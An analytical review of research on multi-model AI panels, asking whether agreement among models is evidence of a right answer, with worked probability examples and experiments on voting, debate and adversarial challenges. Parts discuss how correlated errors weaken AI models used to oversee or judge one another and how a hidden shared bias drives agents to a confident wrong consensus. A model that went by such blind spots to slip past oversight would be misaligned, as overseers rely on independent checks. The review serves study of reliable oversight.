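The hardest questions about Colombian law had similar problems. Two asked about a government resolution that the models hadn't been given, one depended on a court ruling from after their training, and one had an option that read "thirty percent (10%)". When every model fails such a question, that is little evidence of a shared misconception. But it shows that a panel can agree without having the document it needs, which could easily happen when a company asks about its own contracts or software.

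Bradley also found that an agent's answers can agree with one another even when they don't depend on the question. He gave GPT-4o nine reading-comprehension questions without their passages, 1,200 times each. On three of them, it chose the same wrong answer more than 99% of the time. When he removed the questions too and asked it to pick from the answers alone, it still chose the same answer very consistently in at least one case.

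### Stronger models and shared mistakes

Better models make fewer mistakes, but the mistakes they still make may be more alike. Goel, Strüber and colleagues (2025), in *Great Models Think Alike and this Undermines AI Oversight*, compared 130 models on two large sets of questions. Since accurate models agree often just because they are both right, the comparison needs a measure that allows for accuracy. The simplest version is

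κ = (observed overlap − expected overlap) / (1 − expected overlap)

where the overlap is the share of questions that two models both get right or both get wrong. If two independent models are each right 90% of the time, both will be right on 81% of questions and both wrong on 1%, so the expected overlap is 82%. If the observed overlap is 91%, κ is 0.09/0.18, or 0.5. A score of 0 means that the models overlap no more than independent ones would. Goel and colleagues used a more detailed version that treats different wrong answers as disagreement and takes account of how much probability a model gives to each option.

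They sorted the models into five groups by accuracy and compared each one with models from other developers in its group. More accurate models had higher scores. If this trend has continued, replacing a panel's weak models with strong ones will reduce the total number of mistakes but make the agents less likely to catch those that remain.

### Forecasts and questions without a checker

A result from forecasting seems even more alarming. *The Oracle's Fingerprint* (Spiro, 2026) asked GPT-4o, Claude Sonnet and Gemini 1.5 Pro for the probability of each of 568 events from the forecasting site Metaculus. The correlations between their errors ranged from 0.74 to 0.82. Spiro concludes that the three models are in effect a single oracle with some noise.

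These correlations don't show that. Spiro calculates an error as the forecast minus the outcome, where the outcome is 1 if the event happened and 0 if it didn't. The same outcome goes into every model's error, so the errors move together even if the forecasts have nothing in common. Suppose half the events happen and two programs each forecast a random number between 0 and 1. The outcomes have a variance of 1/4 and the random numbers have a variance of 1/12, so the correlation between the programs' errors is

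(1/4) / (1/4 + 1/12) = 0.75

Two independent random-number generators would therefore score about as high as Spiro's models. The models' forecasts were better than random, but the correlation doesn't show how much of their error was shared. A more convincing sign of shared error is that all three models overestimated how often events would happen, by 7 to 14 percentage points on average. Averaging their forecasts wouldn't remove this shared bias.

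In *Consensus is Not Verification*, Denisov-Blanch, Kazdan and colleagues (2026) tested whether voting improves answers when they can't be checked automatically. Five open-weight models each answered every yes-or-no question 25 times, giving 125 votes per question. The researchers used 100 questions each on everyday reasoning, general facts and future events, plus 35 expert-level questions from Humanity's Last Exam.

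Neither plain voting nor giving more weight to confident answers consistently beat a single answer. On the factual questions, voting raised the accuracy of GPT-oss-20B from 74% to 80% but left the larger GPT-oss-120B at 80%. The models were better at predicting how other models would vote than at judging whether their own answers were right.

Voting had little chance of helping on two of these four sets. On the expert questions, the individual models were right between 10% and 28% of the time, which is much worse than tossing a coin. Humanity's Last Exam was built from questions that leading models had failed, so it contains an unusually large share of traps, and Condorcet's theorem predicts that voting will lower accuracy on those. On the questions about future events, every method scored close to chance, and a vote among random guesses is no more accurate than a single guess. The results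 show that voting can't create knowledge the models lack, but they are weaker evidence about ordinary questions, which models usually get right.

Models can agree on a question even when none of them knows anything about it. Denisov-Blanch and colleagues showed models 10,000 strings of 32 random characters and told them to choose A, B, C or D. There was no right answer, but some pairs of models agreed more than chance would predict, with scores as high as 0.35 on a scale where 0 is chance and 1 is complete agreement. The score already allows for a model's general preference for one letter, so the models must have been responding to the strings in similar ways, perhaps by tending to pick a letter that appeared in the string.

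### Why the number of possible answers matters

If a question has many possible wrong answers, agents that make mistakes will often make different ones, and a match is stronger evidence. Liu gives a formula for how often every member of a panel will choose the same wrong answer. It uses the number of models, M, their average accuracy, a, and the correlation between their errors, ρ. The last ingredient is s, the chance that a model that is wrong has chosen the most tempting wrong answer. With k = 1/ρ − 1, the probability is

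s^M × (1 − a) × [(1 − a)k + 1]/(k + 1) × … × [(1 − a)k + M − 1]/(k + M − 1)

Each term other than s^M is the chance that the next model is wrong when all the previous ones were. For four models with a = 0.8 and ρ = 0.4, k is 1.5 and the terms are 20%, 52%, 66% and 73%. Their product is 5%, which is the chance that all four are wrong. If the models were independent, that chance would be 0.16%.

If all four models are wrong, s^M is the probability that they all choose the most tempting wrong answer. When each wrong model chooses that answer 90% of the time, all four give it on 3.3% of questions. When each chooses it 30% of the time, all four give it on only 0.04%. The models are equally accurate in both cases, and their errors are equally correlated, but unanimity is far more reliable in the second.

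Liu's four models never all agreed on a wrong answer in 60 AIME problems, but they did on 3% of the GPQA questions and 14% of the MMLU-Pro questions. Ding's results fit this pattern. GPT-4.1 models' agreement with themselves was a better guide to correctness on AIME, which has a thousand possible answers, than on GPQA, which has four. Models can still agree on a wrong answer to an open-answer problem, as Liu's panel did on 4% of the olympiad problems.

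People often give panels questions with few possible answers, such as whether to release a program or whether to keep code in one repository. A yes-or-no question has only one wrong answer, so s is 1 and all the agents that are wrong agree. Agreement is more informative when the question is more specific. If two agents separately name the same line of a program as faulty, that is much better evidence of a fault than if both say only that the program has one.

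### The dispute over how much agreement to expect

Claims that models agree too much depend on how much they ought to agree. In *The Subjectivity of Monoculture*, Jo, Garg and Raghavan (2026) argue that researchers' choices largely determine the result. Garg also worked on Kim and colleagues' study, so he is partly criticizing his own earlier work.

To decide what counts as too much, researchers need a null model, a description of how often the models would agree if nothing but the factors in that description connected them. Goel and colleagues' null model uses the models' accuracy, and Kim and colleagues' assumes that wrong answers are random. Jo and colleagues added the difficulty of each question, using a method that psychologists developed for exams:

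probability of a right answer = Φ(aθ + d)

Here θ is the model's ability, d is how easy the question is, a is how much ability matters on that question, and Φ turns the total into a probability. If two models miss the same question just because it is hard, this null model doesn't count the match as excess agreement. When Jo and colleagues applied it to the Helm data, most of the excess agreement disappeared, and some pairs of models agreed slightly less than expected.

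In the panel with trap questions, agents are right 82% of the time. A null model based only on accuracy therefore predicts that two of them will be both right or both wrong on 70% of questions. The actual figure is 82%, which gives a κ of 0.39 and looks like a serious problem. A null model that also accounts for which questions are traps predicts 82%, so it shows no excess agreement. Whichever null model is used, when at least four agents agree, they are wrong 10% of the time.

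Researchers also have to estimate difficulty from the models' own answers, so a question that every model misses looks hard. When Jo and colleagues included only OpenAI's models from Helm, there seemed to be almost no excess agreement. The similarity among those models became visible after the researchers added other companies' models, some of which correctly answered questions that all of OpenAI's models had missed. A group of very similar models can therefore look independent if it isn't compared with models that are different enough.

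For this reason, Jo and colleagues can't say whether the Helm models are independent once difficulty is taken into account. But they conclude that the Hugging Face models, which come from a wider range of developers, agree more than they would if they were independent. Those models fell into two groups that seemed to reflect who had made them and how, more than what they were good at. Jo and colleagues also prove that a flexible enough null model can explain any pattern of agreement, so finding no excess agreement doesn't prove that models are independent.

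Goel and colleagues had also considered difficulty, and found that models were only slightly more alike on harder questions. They concluded that difficulty didn't explain why stronger models make more similar mistakes. But they were explaining a trend across models, while Jo and colleagues were asking how much agreement there is to explain. The trend could be real even if earlier studies overstated the excess agreement.

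The reason for a shared mistake matters to someone choosing models. If the question is hard, a model from another company will probably fail too, and the panel needs better information or a person who knows the subject. If the mistake comes from similar training, a model with different training might avoid it. But someone deciding how far to trust an agreed answer needs to know how often such answers are wrong on similar questions, whatever the cause, and that figure is the same under every null model.

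Most of these figures come from exams, and models may agree less on the questions people actually ask. Jordanova (2026) asked five leading models to rate 1,000 claims that users had submitted to a fact-checking platform, on a five-point scale from true to false. Of the 997 claims that all five rated, the models failed to reach a consensus on 63%, and their ratings were at least two points apart on 23%. Agreeing on a five-point scale is harder than agreeing on a yes-or-no answer, but models that shared every mistake could hardly disagree this often. They could still share mistakes on the claims where they agreed.

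## Whether early agreement should count as a warning

Christopher Allen's remark that a dissent quota treats convergence as a signal of failure could mean three things. It could mean that agreement makes error more likely, so a reader who learns that five agents agreed at once should trust their answer less than before. It could mean that agreement is weaker evidence than it seems, so the reader should trust the answer more, but not as much as if the five had reached it independently. Or it could mean that agreement is a good time to spend resources on a check, which might be true even when answers are nearly always right, if the mistakes are serious enough.

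The slogan "Agreement is a bug" suggests that agreement makes error more likely. Most of the evidence behind it, such as the finding that models share errors, supports only the weaker claim that agreement is weaker evidence of a correct answer than it seems.

### Whether agreement makes error more likely

The argument that it does goes roughly like this:

1. Agents on a panel can all have the same wrong answer.
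2. When they do, they agree early, because none of them has a reason to object.
3. When a panel is right, it usually gets there by arguing, so it agrees late.
4. Early agreement is therefore commoner when the panel is wrong than when it is right, and seeing it should lower a reader's confidence.

Shared errors are well documented, and agents that start with the same mistake tend to agree at once. Some correct answers take longer to reach, but on an easy question every agent starts with the right answer, so they also agree at once.

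Early agreement should lower confidence in a panel's answer only if it is more common among wrong answers than among right ones. It isn't enough that most wrong answers come with early agreement, because most right answers may too.

Where the rate of early agreement can be estimated for both right and wrong answers, it is higher for the right ones. In *Design and Evaluation of Multi-Agent AI Oracle Systems for Prediction Market Resolution* (2026), three models judged how 1,189 prediction-market questions had turned out. They agreed in the first round on 1,002 and were right on 80% of those. On the other 187, accuracy was about 57%. So roughly 88% of the right answers came with early agreement, compared with 71% of the wrong ones. Early agreement should therefore raise a reader's confidence slightly, from 77% to 80%, whereas a warning would lower it.

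The contrast is sharper in medicine. *Unanimously Wrong* (Wang, Wang and Yang, 2026) studies a system that draws eight answers to each exam question from a small model, Qwen3-8B. If the answers differ, the system looks up documents on the point in dispute and has the model answer again, for up to eight rounds. On MedQA, a set of medical exam questions, all eight answers matched in the first round 59% of the time, and 13.4% of those unanimous answers were wrong. When the system took until the fourth round to finish, 58.2% were wrong. The delay probably didn't cause the extra mistakes, since only hard questions last that long, but late agreement is still a much better warning sign than early agreement.

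Agreement was also associated with higher accuracy in Liu's panel of four different models. When all four gave the same answer, they were right on 77% of the GPQA questions and 70% of the MMLU-Pro questions, far above the panel's overall accuracy on either test.

All these figures are for agreement before the agents have read one another's answers. Agreement after a discussion is less informative, because discussion produces it on almost any question. In *Who Convinced Whom?* (2026), between 94% and 99% of the groups that began divided were unanimous by the twelfth round of debate, compared with about 36% when the agents only reflected. In a shorter debate, groups that went from a two-to-one split to unanimity chose the original majority's answer 73% to 83% of the time. In *From Debate to Decision* (2026), the agents unanimously agreed on a wrong answer within three rounds for 24% of the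 1,963 questions on which they had initially disagreed.

The trigger in the Council of High Intelligence fires only after the second round, so it can't separate agreement the agents brought to the discussion from agreement the discussion produced. A designer who wants to use agreement as evidence should record it after the first round.

### When unanimity is too good to be true

Agreement does lower confidence in some circumstances, and people noticed this long before there were panels of AI models. In the Babylonian Talmud, Rav Kahana states that if every judge in a capital case favours conviction, the court acquits. The Talmud's explanation (Sanhedrin 17a, in the translation on Sefaria) starts from a rule that a court could not convict on the day it heard the evidence, because a judge might think overnight of a reason to acquit. If all the judges already favour conviction, nobody is left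 to look for such a reason.

Gunn, Chapeau-Blondeau and colleagues (2016), in *Too good to be true*, defend the rule statistically, using police line-ups as their main example. From earlier experiments, they estimate that a witness picks out a guilty suspect 52% of the time and an innocent one 13% of the time. They then suppose that 1% of line-ups are biased, perhaps because the suspect looks conspicuous, and that in a biased line-up each witness picks the suspect 90% of the time, guilty or not. If guilt and innocence are equally likely beforehand, the probability of guilt after n witnesses have all picked the suspect is

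(0.99 × 0.52ⁿ + 0.01 × 0.9ⁿ) / (0.99 × 0.52ⁿ + 0.99 × 0.13ⁿ + 0.02 × 0.9ⁿ)

| Witnesses, all picking the suspect | Probability of guilt |
|---|---|
| 1 | 79% |
| 3 | 94% |
| 5 | 88% |
| 10 | 59% |
| 23 | 50% |

If ten witnesses each recognise a guilty suspect about half the time, all ten would pick him in only about one in 700 fair line-ups. In a biased line-up, all ten would pick him about one time in three. Agreement among all ten is therefore a sign of bias, and picks from a biased line-up are no evidence of guilt. The case would be stronger if a few witnesses disagreed. By the same figures, the probability of guilt is 82% if nine of the ten pick the suspect and 97% if eight do.

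Even here, the probability falls only to the 50% where it started, so too much agreement cancels the evidence of guilt but doesn't become evidence of innocence. The Talmudic court could still acquit, because its rules required a larger majority to convict than to acquit. A panel choosing between two software designs has no such default.

The Talmud's own reason is closer than the statistical one to the case for a dissent quota. It concerns whether anyone will look for the other side's arguments, and it would apply even if the judges were completely reliable. But the court's remedy was to acquit, not to order a judge to argue for the defence.

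A panel of models behaves like the line-up only if a hidden failure pushes the agents towards the same wrong answer and they follow it more reliably than they find the right answer on ordinary questions. Models clearly can meet the first condition. *Auditing Multi-Agent LLM Reasoning Trees Outperforms Majority Vote and LLM-as-Judge* (2026) calls such agreement "confabulation consensus" and describes it as the effect of a hidden bias that, when active, makes many agents more likely to give the same wrong answer.

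Whether unanimity is a warning depends on how good the agents are. Suppose five agents are each right 70% of the time on ordinary questions, and one question in ten contains a trap that catches each of them 95% of the time. Unanimous votes would be wrong 34% of the time and four-to-one votes only 12%, so unanimity would be a warning. In the earlier example, the agents were right on ordinary questions as often as they were wrong on traps, and unanimous and four-to-one votes were equally reliable. With better agents, unanimous votes would be more reliable.

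So the paradox is a danger mainly for large panels of weak or erratic agents that share a strong misconception. It poorly describes capable models on ordinary questions, where successful panels are normally unanimous.

The more modest claim, that agreement is weaker evidence than it seems, has much better support. Hossain, Yousefi and Lim (2026), in *Agreement Overstates Evidence*, found an average correlation of 0.21 between the errors of ten models acting as judges. With that correlation, averaging ten judges reduces error only about as much as averaging three or four independent ones. The panel's agreement is therefore still evidence, but weaker evidence than agreement among ten independent judges would be.

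### When a challenge is worth making

A check can be worth paying for even when the agreed answer is probably right. Suppose a share e of agreed answers are wrong, and a challenge repairs a share b of the wrong answers and breaks a share h of the right ones. The gain in accuracy is eb and the loss is (1 − e)h, so the challenge helps only if

eb > (1 − e)h

If e = 0.10, then 100 of every 1,000 agreed answers are wrong and 900 are right. Suppose a challenge corrects 30% of the wrong answers (b = 0.30) and makes 5% of the right ones wrong (h = 0.05). It then fixes 30 answers and spoils 45. At this error rate, b must be nine times h for the challenge to break even.

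| Agreed answers that are wrong (e) | Break-even ratio of b to h |
|---|---|
| 1% | 99 |
| 5% | 19 |
| 10% | 9 |
| 20% | 4 |
| 50% | 1 |

*When Should LLMs Trust Their Own Revisions?* (2026) describes the same effect in single models that revise their own answers. A more accurate model has more right answers that revision can break. According to *A Probabilistic Inference Scaling Theory for LLM Self-Correction* (2025), if the two rates stay constant, repeated revision moves accuracy towards b/(b + h), which in the example is 0.30/0.35, or 86%. A panel whose agreed answers are right 80% of the time would improve towards 86%, and a panel that is right 90% of the time would get worse.

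A trigger that fires on every agreement produces mostly false alarms. When e is 0.10, 90% of its alarms are false. These waste only time and money if h is zero, as when the coordinator records the objection for a reader and leaves the answer alone. They reduce accuracy when agents respond by abandoning right answers. A designer therefore can't judge a quota by its false alarms alone and needs to measure b and h, as *Correction and Corruption* (2026) proposes for steps in such procedures.

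Wang and colleagues measured these rates on the 746 unanimous MedQA answers. For each answer, they had the model search for documents that might contradict it. Eight copies then answered again with those documents and an instruction to reconsider as a devil's advocate would ask, but to change only if the evidence warranted it. The majority abandoned 14.0% of the wrong answers and 4.2% of the right ones, a ratio of 3.3. At an error rate of 13.4%, the ratio would have to be about 6.5 to break even. The majority abandoned 14 wrong answers and about 27 right ones, and some of the 14 may have moved to another wrong answer, so a panel that adopted the new answers would have become less accurate.

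Wang and colleagues combine the results of the challenge with a measure of whether the eight explanations support one another, and refer doubtful questions to a clinician instead of adopting the changed answers. The challenge was a poor way to correct answers but a fairly good way to choose which ones a person should look at, because about a third of the unanimous answers it overturned had been wrong, compared with 13% of all unanimous answers.

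Their control experiments count against a quota that only orders agents to doubt. With the devil's-advocate instruction but no documents, the majority kept its answer on all 746 questions. With documents about other questions, it changed 1.0% of its wrong answers. With the real counter-evidence and a neutral instruction, it changed 12.0% of its wrong answers and 3.6% of its right ones, nearly as many as in the full version. Almost all of the effect therefore came from the documents. However, the devil's-advocate instruction discouraged changes without good evidence, and the experiments tested only one small model. A bolder instruction might have changed more answers, but it might also have turned more right answers wrong.

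In one case, a search for objections corrected a unanimous mistake. A patient who had spent a week in hospital after a stroke developed pneumonia, and all eight copies blamed the bacterium that commonly causes it outside hospitals. The search turned up documents about pneumonia caught in hospital, and all eight switched to the right bacterium. The decisive fact, the hospital stay, was already in the question, so an agent that had to write a steelman might have noticed it too, but only if it had gone back to the question instead of inventing a general objection.

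Models often fail to repair a wrong answer even when the warning is always accurate. In *Reflection or Re-Generation?* (2026), five models were told whether their first answer was right, but not what the right answer was. They repaired between 17% and 41% of their wrong answers, while choosing again at random would have repaired 33%. If the repair rate is 40% and 10% of the challenged answers are wrong (e = 0.10), challenges raise accuracy only if they spoil fewer than one right answer in 22. Pressure from other agents makes this harder. *Easier to Mislead Than to Correct* (Qu, Fu and Hu, 2026) compared unanimous peers with divided ones and found that unanimity increased harmful changes when the peers were wrong much more than it increased helpful changes when they were right.

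### Stakes, cost and where to spend the check

Accuracy counts every mistake equally, but users may not. If repairing a wrong answer is worth G, breaking a right one costs L, and the challenge itself costs C, it is worth making when

ebG − (1 − e)hL > C

The challenge that repairs 30% and breaks 5% at e = 0.10 can be worthwhile for a panel that approves software releases, even though it makes the panel less accurate. If stopping a dangerous release saves $10,000 and delaying a sound one costs $500, each challenge gains about $278 on average, before the cost of running it. If both mistakes cost $10,000, each challenge loses $150. Higher stakes justify a challenge when missing a fault is much worse than raising a false alarm, but not by themselves.

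Even if checking agreed answers is worthwhile, checking disputed ones may catch more errors. The 187 questions that the prediction-market panel disputed contained about 81 wrong answers, while a random 187 of the agreed ones would contain about 37. It therefore makes sense to start with the disputes, as *Graduated Dissent* proposes. Liu tested a version in which two models answer every problem and two more join only if the first two disagree. On competition mathematics, this matched the full panel's accuracy with 2.2 model calls per problem instead of four.

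However, checking only disputes misses every error the models share, and all three models had agreed on about 71% of the prediction-market panel's wrong answers. Once the disputes are settled, a designer with money left should check some of the agreements, starting with those where a mistake would do the most harm.

### Telling a harmful change from a helpful one

It is difficult to improve the ratio of b to h by letting agents reconsider freely and then blocking the harmful changes. As Hu (2026) explains in *One Axis, No Brake*, a change is harmful exactly when the first answer was right. Telling harmful changes from helpful ones is therefore the same problem as telling whether the first answer was right, and a system that could do that reliably would have little need for a discussion.

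The point follows from the definitions, so the experiments instead measure how well signals from a model predict whether its answer is right. Small and medium-sized open models answered multiple-choice questions, saw a summary of how other agents had supposedly voted, and answered again. Hu tested several signals of whether the first answer was right, including the model's stated confidence, the probability it gave to its answer, and its internal state. Each signal's score, called AUROC, is the chance that it ranks a randomly chosen right answer above a randomly chosen wrong one. Random guessing scores 0.5 and a perfect signal scores 1. The best signals scored between 0.64 and 0.89 across six model families.

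A filter based on confidence caught about 95% of the harmful changes only by blocking most of the helpful ones too. A classifier given the model's written reasons for changing its answer scored 0.46, no better than chance. Hu also adjusted the models' internal states to raise or lower their confidence in their first answers. Within the normal range, this changed how often the models switched answers but not whether the switches were good.

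"No brake" is still a little too strong, because even an imperfect filter can lift a system past the break-even point. Under Hu's assumptions about filters, one with an AUROC of 0.89 would block about 81% of harmful changes and 19% of helpful ones, making the ratio of b to h about four times as large. One with an AUROC of 0.64 would make it only one and a half times as large. If such filters worked on the medical system, the better one would raise its ratio from 3.3 to about 14, well above the 6.5 it needed, and the worse one only to about 5.

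Hu also let groups of 6 to 24 agents revise their answers over three rounds. On TruthfulQA, a test built around common misconceptions, groups that started mostly right ended with the right consensus 71% to 100% of the time, compared with 0% to 32% for groups that started mostly wrong. Adding agents made no difference. Mixed groups were less accurate than their best member, and majorities outvoted correct minorities on 71% to 100% of the questions where such minorities arose.

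Each run had only about 5 to 21 such questions. The prompts told agents to return an answer and a confidence rating without any reasoning, so agents in a correct minority could not explain their answers. The result shows what happens when agents count votes, but it is little help in predicting how they would respond to a dissenter who gives evidence.

Simple arithmetic explains much of the lock-in. In Hu's groups, about 61% of the wrong agents chose the same wrong answer, so the right answer becomes the most common answer once about 38% of the group holds it. Hu's model, which also allows for confidence, puts the tipping point at about 37%. If a panel starts out unanimously wrong, the right answer needs half the votes, because all the wrong agents share one answer. Two dissenters on a panel of five, or on the Council's full panel of 18, can't win by numbers even if their orders happen to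 lead them to the right answer, so they have to give the others a reason to switch.

Agents that debate in full also lose right answers. In *The Cost of Consensus* (2026), there were hard general-knowledge questions for which at least one Llama agent found the right answer 69.3% of the time, but the team's answer was right only 45.0% of the time. Some of that gap would exist without any discussion, because a vote usually rejects an answer that only one agent has. The prediction-market panel shows the effect of discussion more clearly because it recorded each change. GPT-4o, whose errors were least like the other models', abandoned 26 right answers during the discussion and corrected 16 wrong ones.

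### What this means for triggers

A trigger based on vote counts faces a problem much like the one Hu describes. A unanimous panel produces the same count whether it is right or wrong, so the trigger can only identify when a check might be worthwhile. Distinguishing right agreements from wrong ones requires other information.

Hu recommends adding information before agents revise their answers, which could come from a document search, an outside test, or agents whose errors are less alike. Agents could also write down in advance what would justify changing their minds, though Hu regards the evidence for this as preliminary. The advice about the mix of peers has the best support. Agents abandoned right answers about 2.2 times as often when they faced a unanimous wrong group as when the group was divided. Hu did not try search or outside tests in these experiments, and the medical results are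 a reason for caution, since counter-evidence there led agents to abandon more right answers than wrong ones.

The timing of an outside test also matters. In *Unanimity Without Persuasion* (2026), a panel of judges voted on candidate solutions and was unanimous on only 25% of them before any debate. At that stage, replacing one judge's vote with the result of an automatic test that ran the code changed the panel's decision in only 8 of 2,037 cases, each time for the better. After a single round of debate, the same replacement changed nothing, because no decision was close enough for one vote to matter. An outside test should come before the discussion, or have the power to overrule the vote.

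### Other warning signs

Agreeing equally often on easy and hard questions may be a better warning sign than agreeing on one question. tianpan.co's *Debate Diversity Collapse* suggests tracking how often agents disagree and comparing the rates for easy and hard questions. If a panel agrees on 95% of easy questions and 60% of hard ones, its agreement carries some information. If it agrees on 95% of both, its agreement probably reflects what the agents have in common.

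A healthy panel should agree early less often on harder questions. This tests the panel as a whole, so it can't identify a particular bad answer, and a panel can pass and still be unreliable. Wang and colleagues' system passed, agreeing at once on 59% of the MedQA questions but only 29% of those in MedXpertQA, a much harder set. Yet 79% of its unanimous answers on the harder set were wrong.

The topic may matter too. Doske (2026), in *Emergent Collaborative Deliberation in Multi-Model AI Systems*, compared 1,478 discussions on 32 topics and found 12.3 percentage points less challenge on contested policy questions than on settled science, the reverse of what one would expect. Models may be holding back on political subjects, but 32 topics is a small number, and nobody knows how much challenge each topic deserved.

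Disagreement in the first round is the easiest signal to get and among the most useful, because it points to questions where errors are common. It misses errors that all the agents share, which only a source outside the panel can expose. For code, that source can be the result of running it. Liu had several models write programs and compared the programs' behaviour on the same inputs. When all of them behaved identically, 95.2% passed a separate set of tests, compared with 52.9% when their behaviour differed. For a strategy decision, the outside source is more likely to be a person or a document that the panel hasn't seen.

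### Six models agree that agreement is dangerous

One test case is an online roundtable hosted by Opper, with six models including GPT-5.5, Claude Opus 4.8 and Gemini 3.5 Flash. A user asked them what rules would stop collective agreement from weakening unique voices and would expose shared biases. All six recommended separate first answers, compulsory adversarial reviews and a record of dissent, and their agreed answer was to treat clean consensus as a warning sign.

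Claude Opus 4.8 wrote that the models had, ironically, agreed almost completely about why agreement is dangerous, and that their agreement was weak evidence because they had learned from similar texts. It also pointed out that none of them had seriously questioned whether more dissent always helps, and that manufactured disagreement can be noise.

Early agreement seems to be weaker evidence than it looks, rather than a sign of error. On that reading, the roundtable's six unanimous answers are worth little more than one, especially since the question had already assumed that agreement was a threat. If agreement made error more likely, the unanimity would count against the roundtable's own advice. There is no answer key for a question like this, but the advice can be compared with experiments. They support collecting separate first answers, which preserves disagreement while it is still informative,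 but not compulsory adversarial review, at least when the reviewers have nothing new to go on. The panel was unanimous about both, so its agreement could not be used to tell the good advice from the bad.
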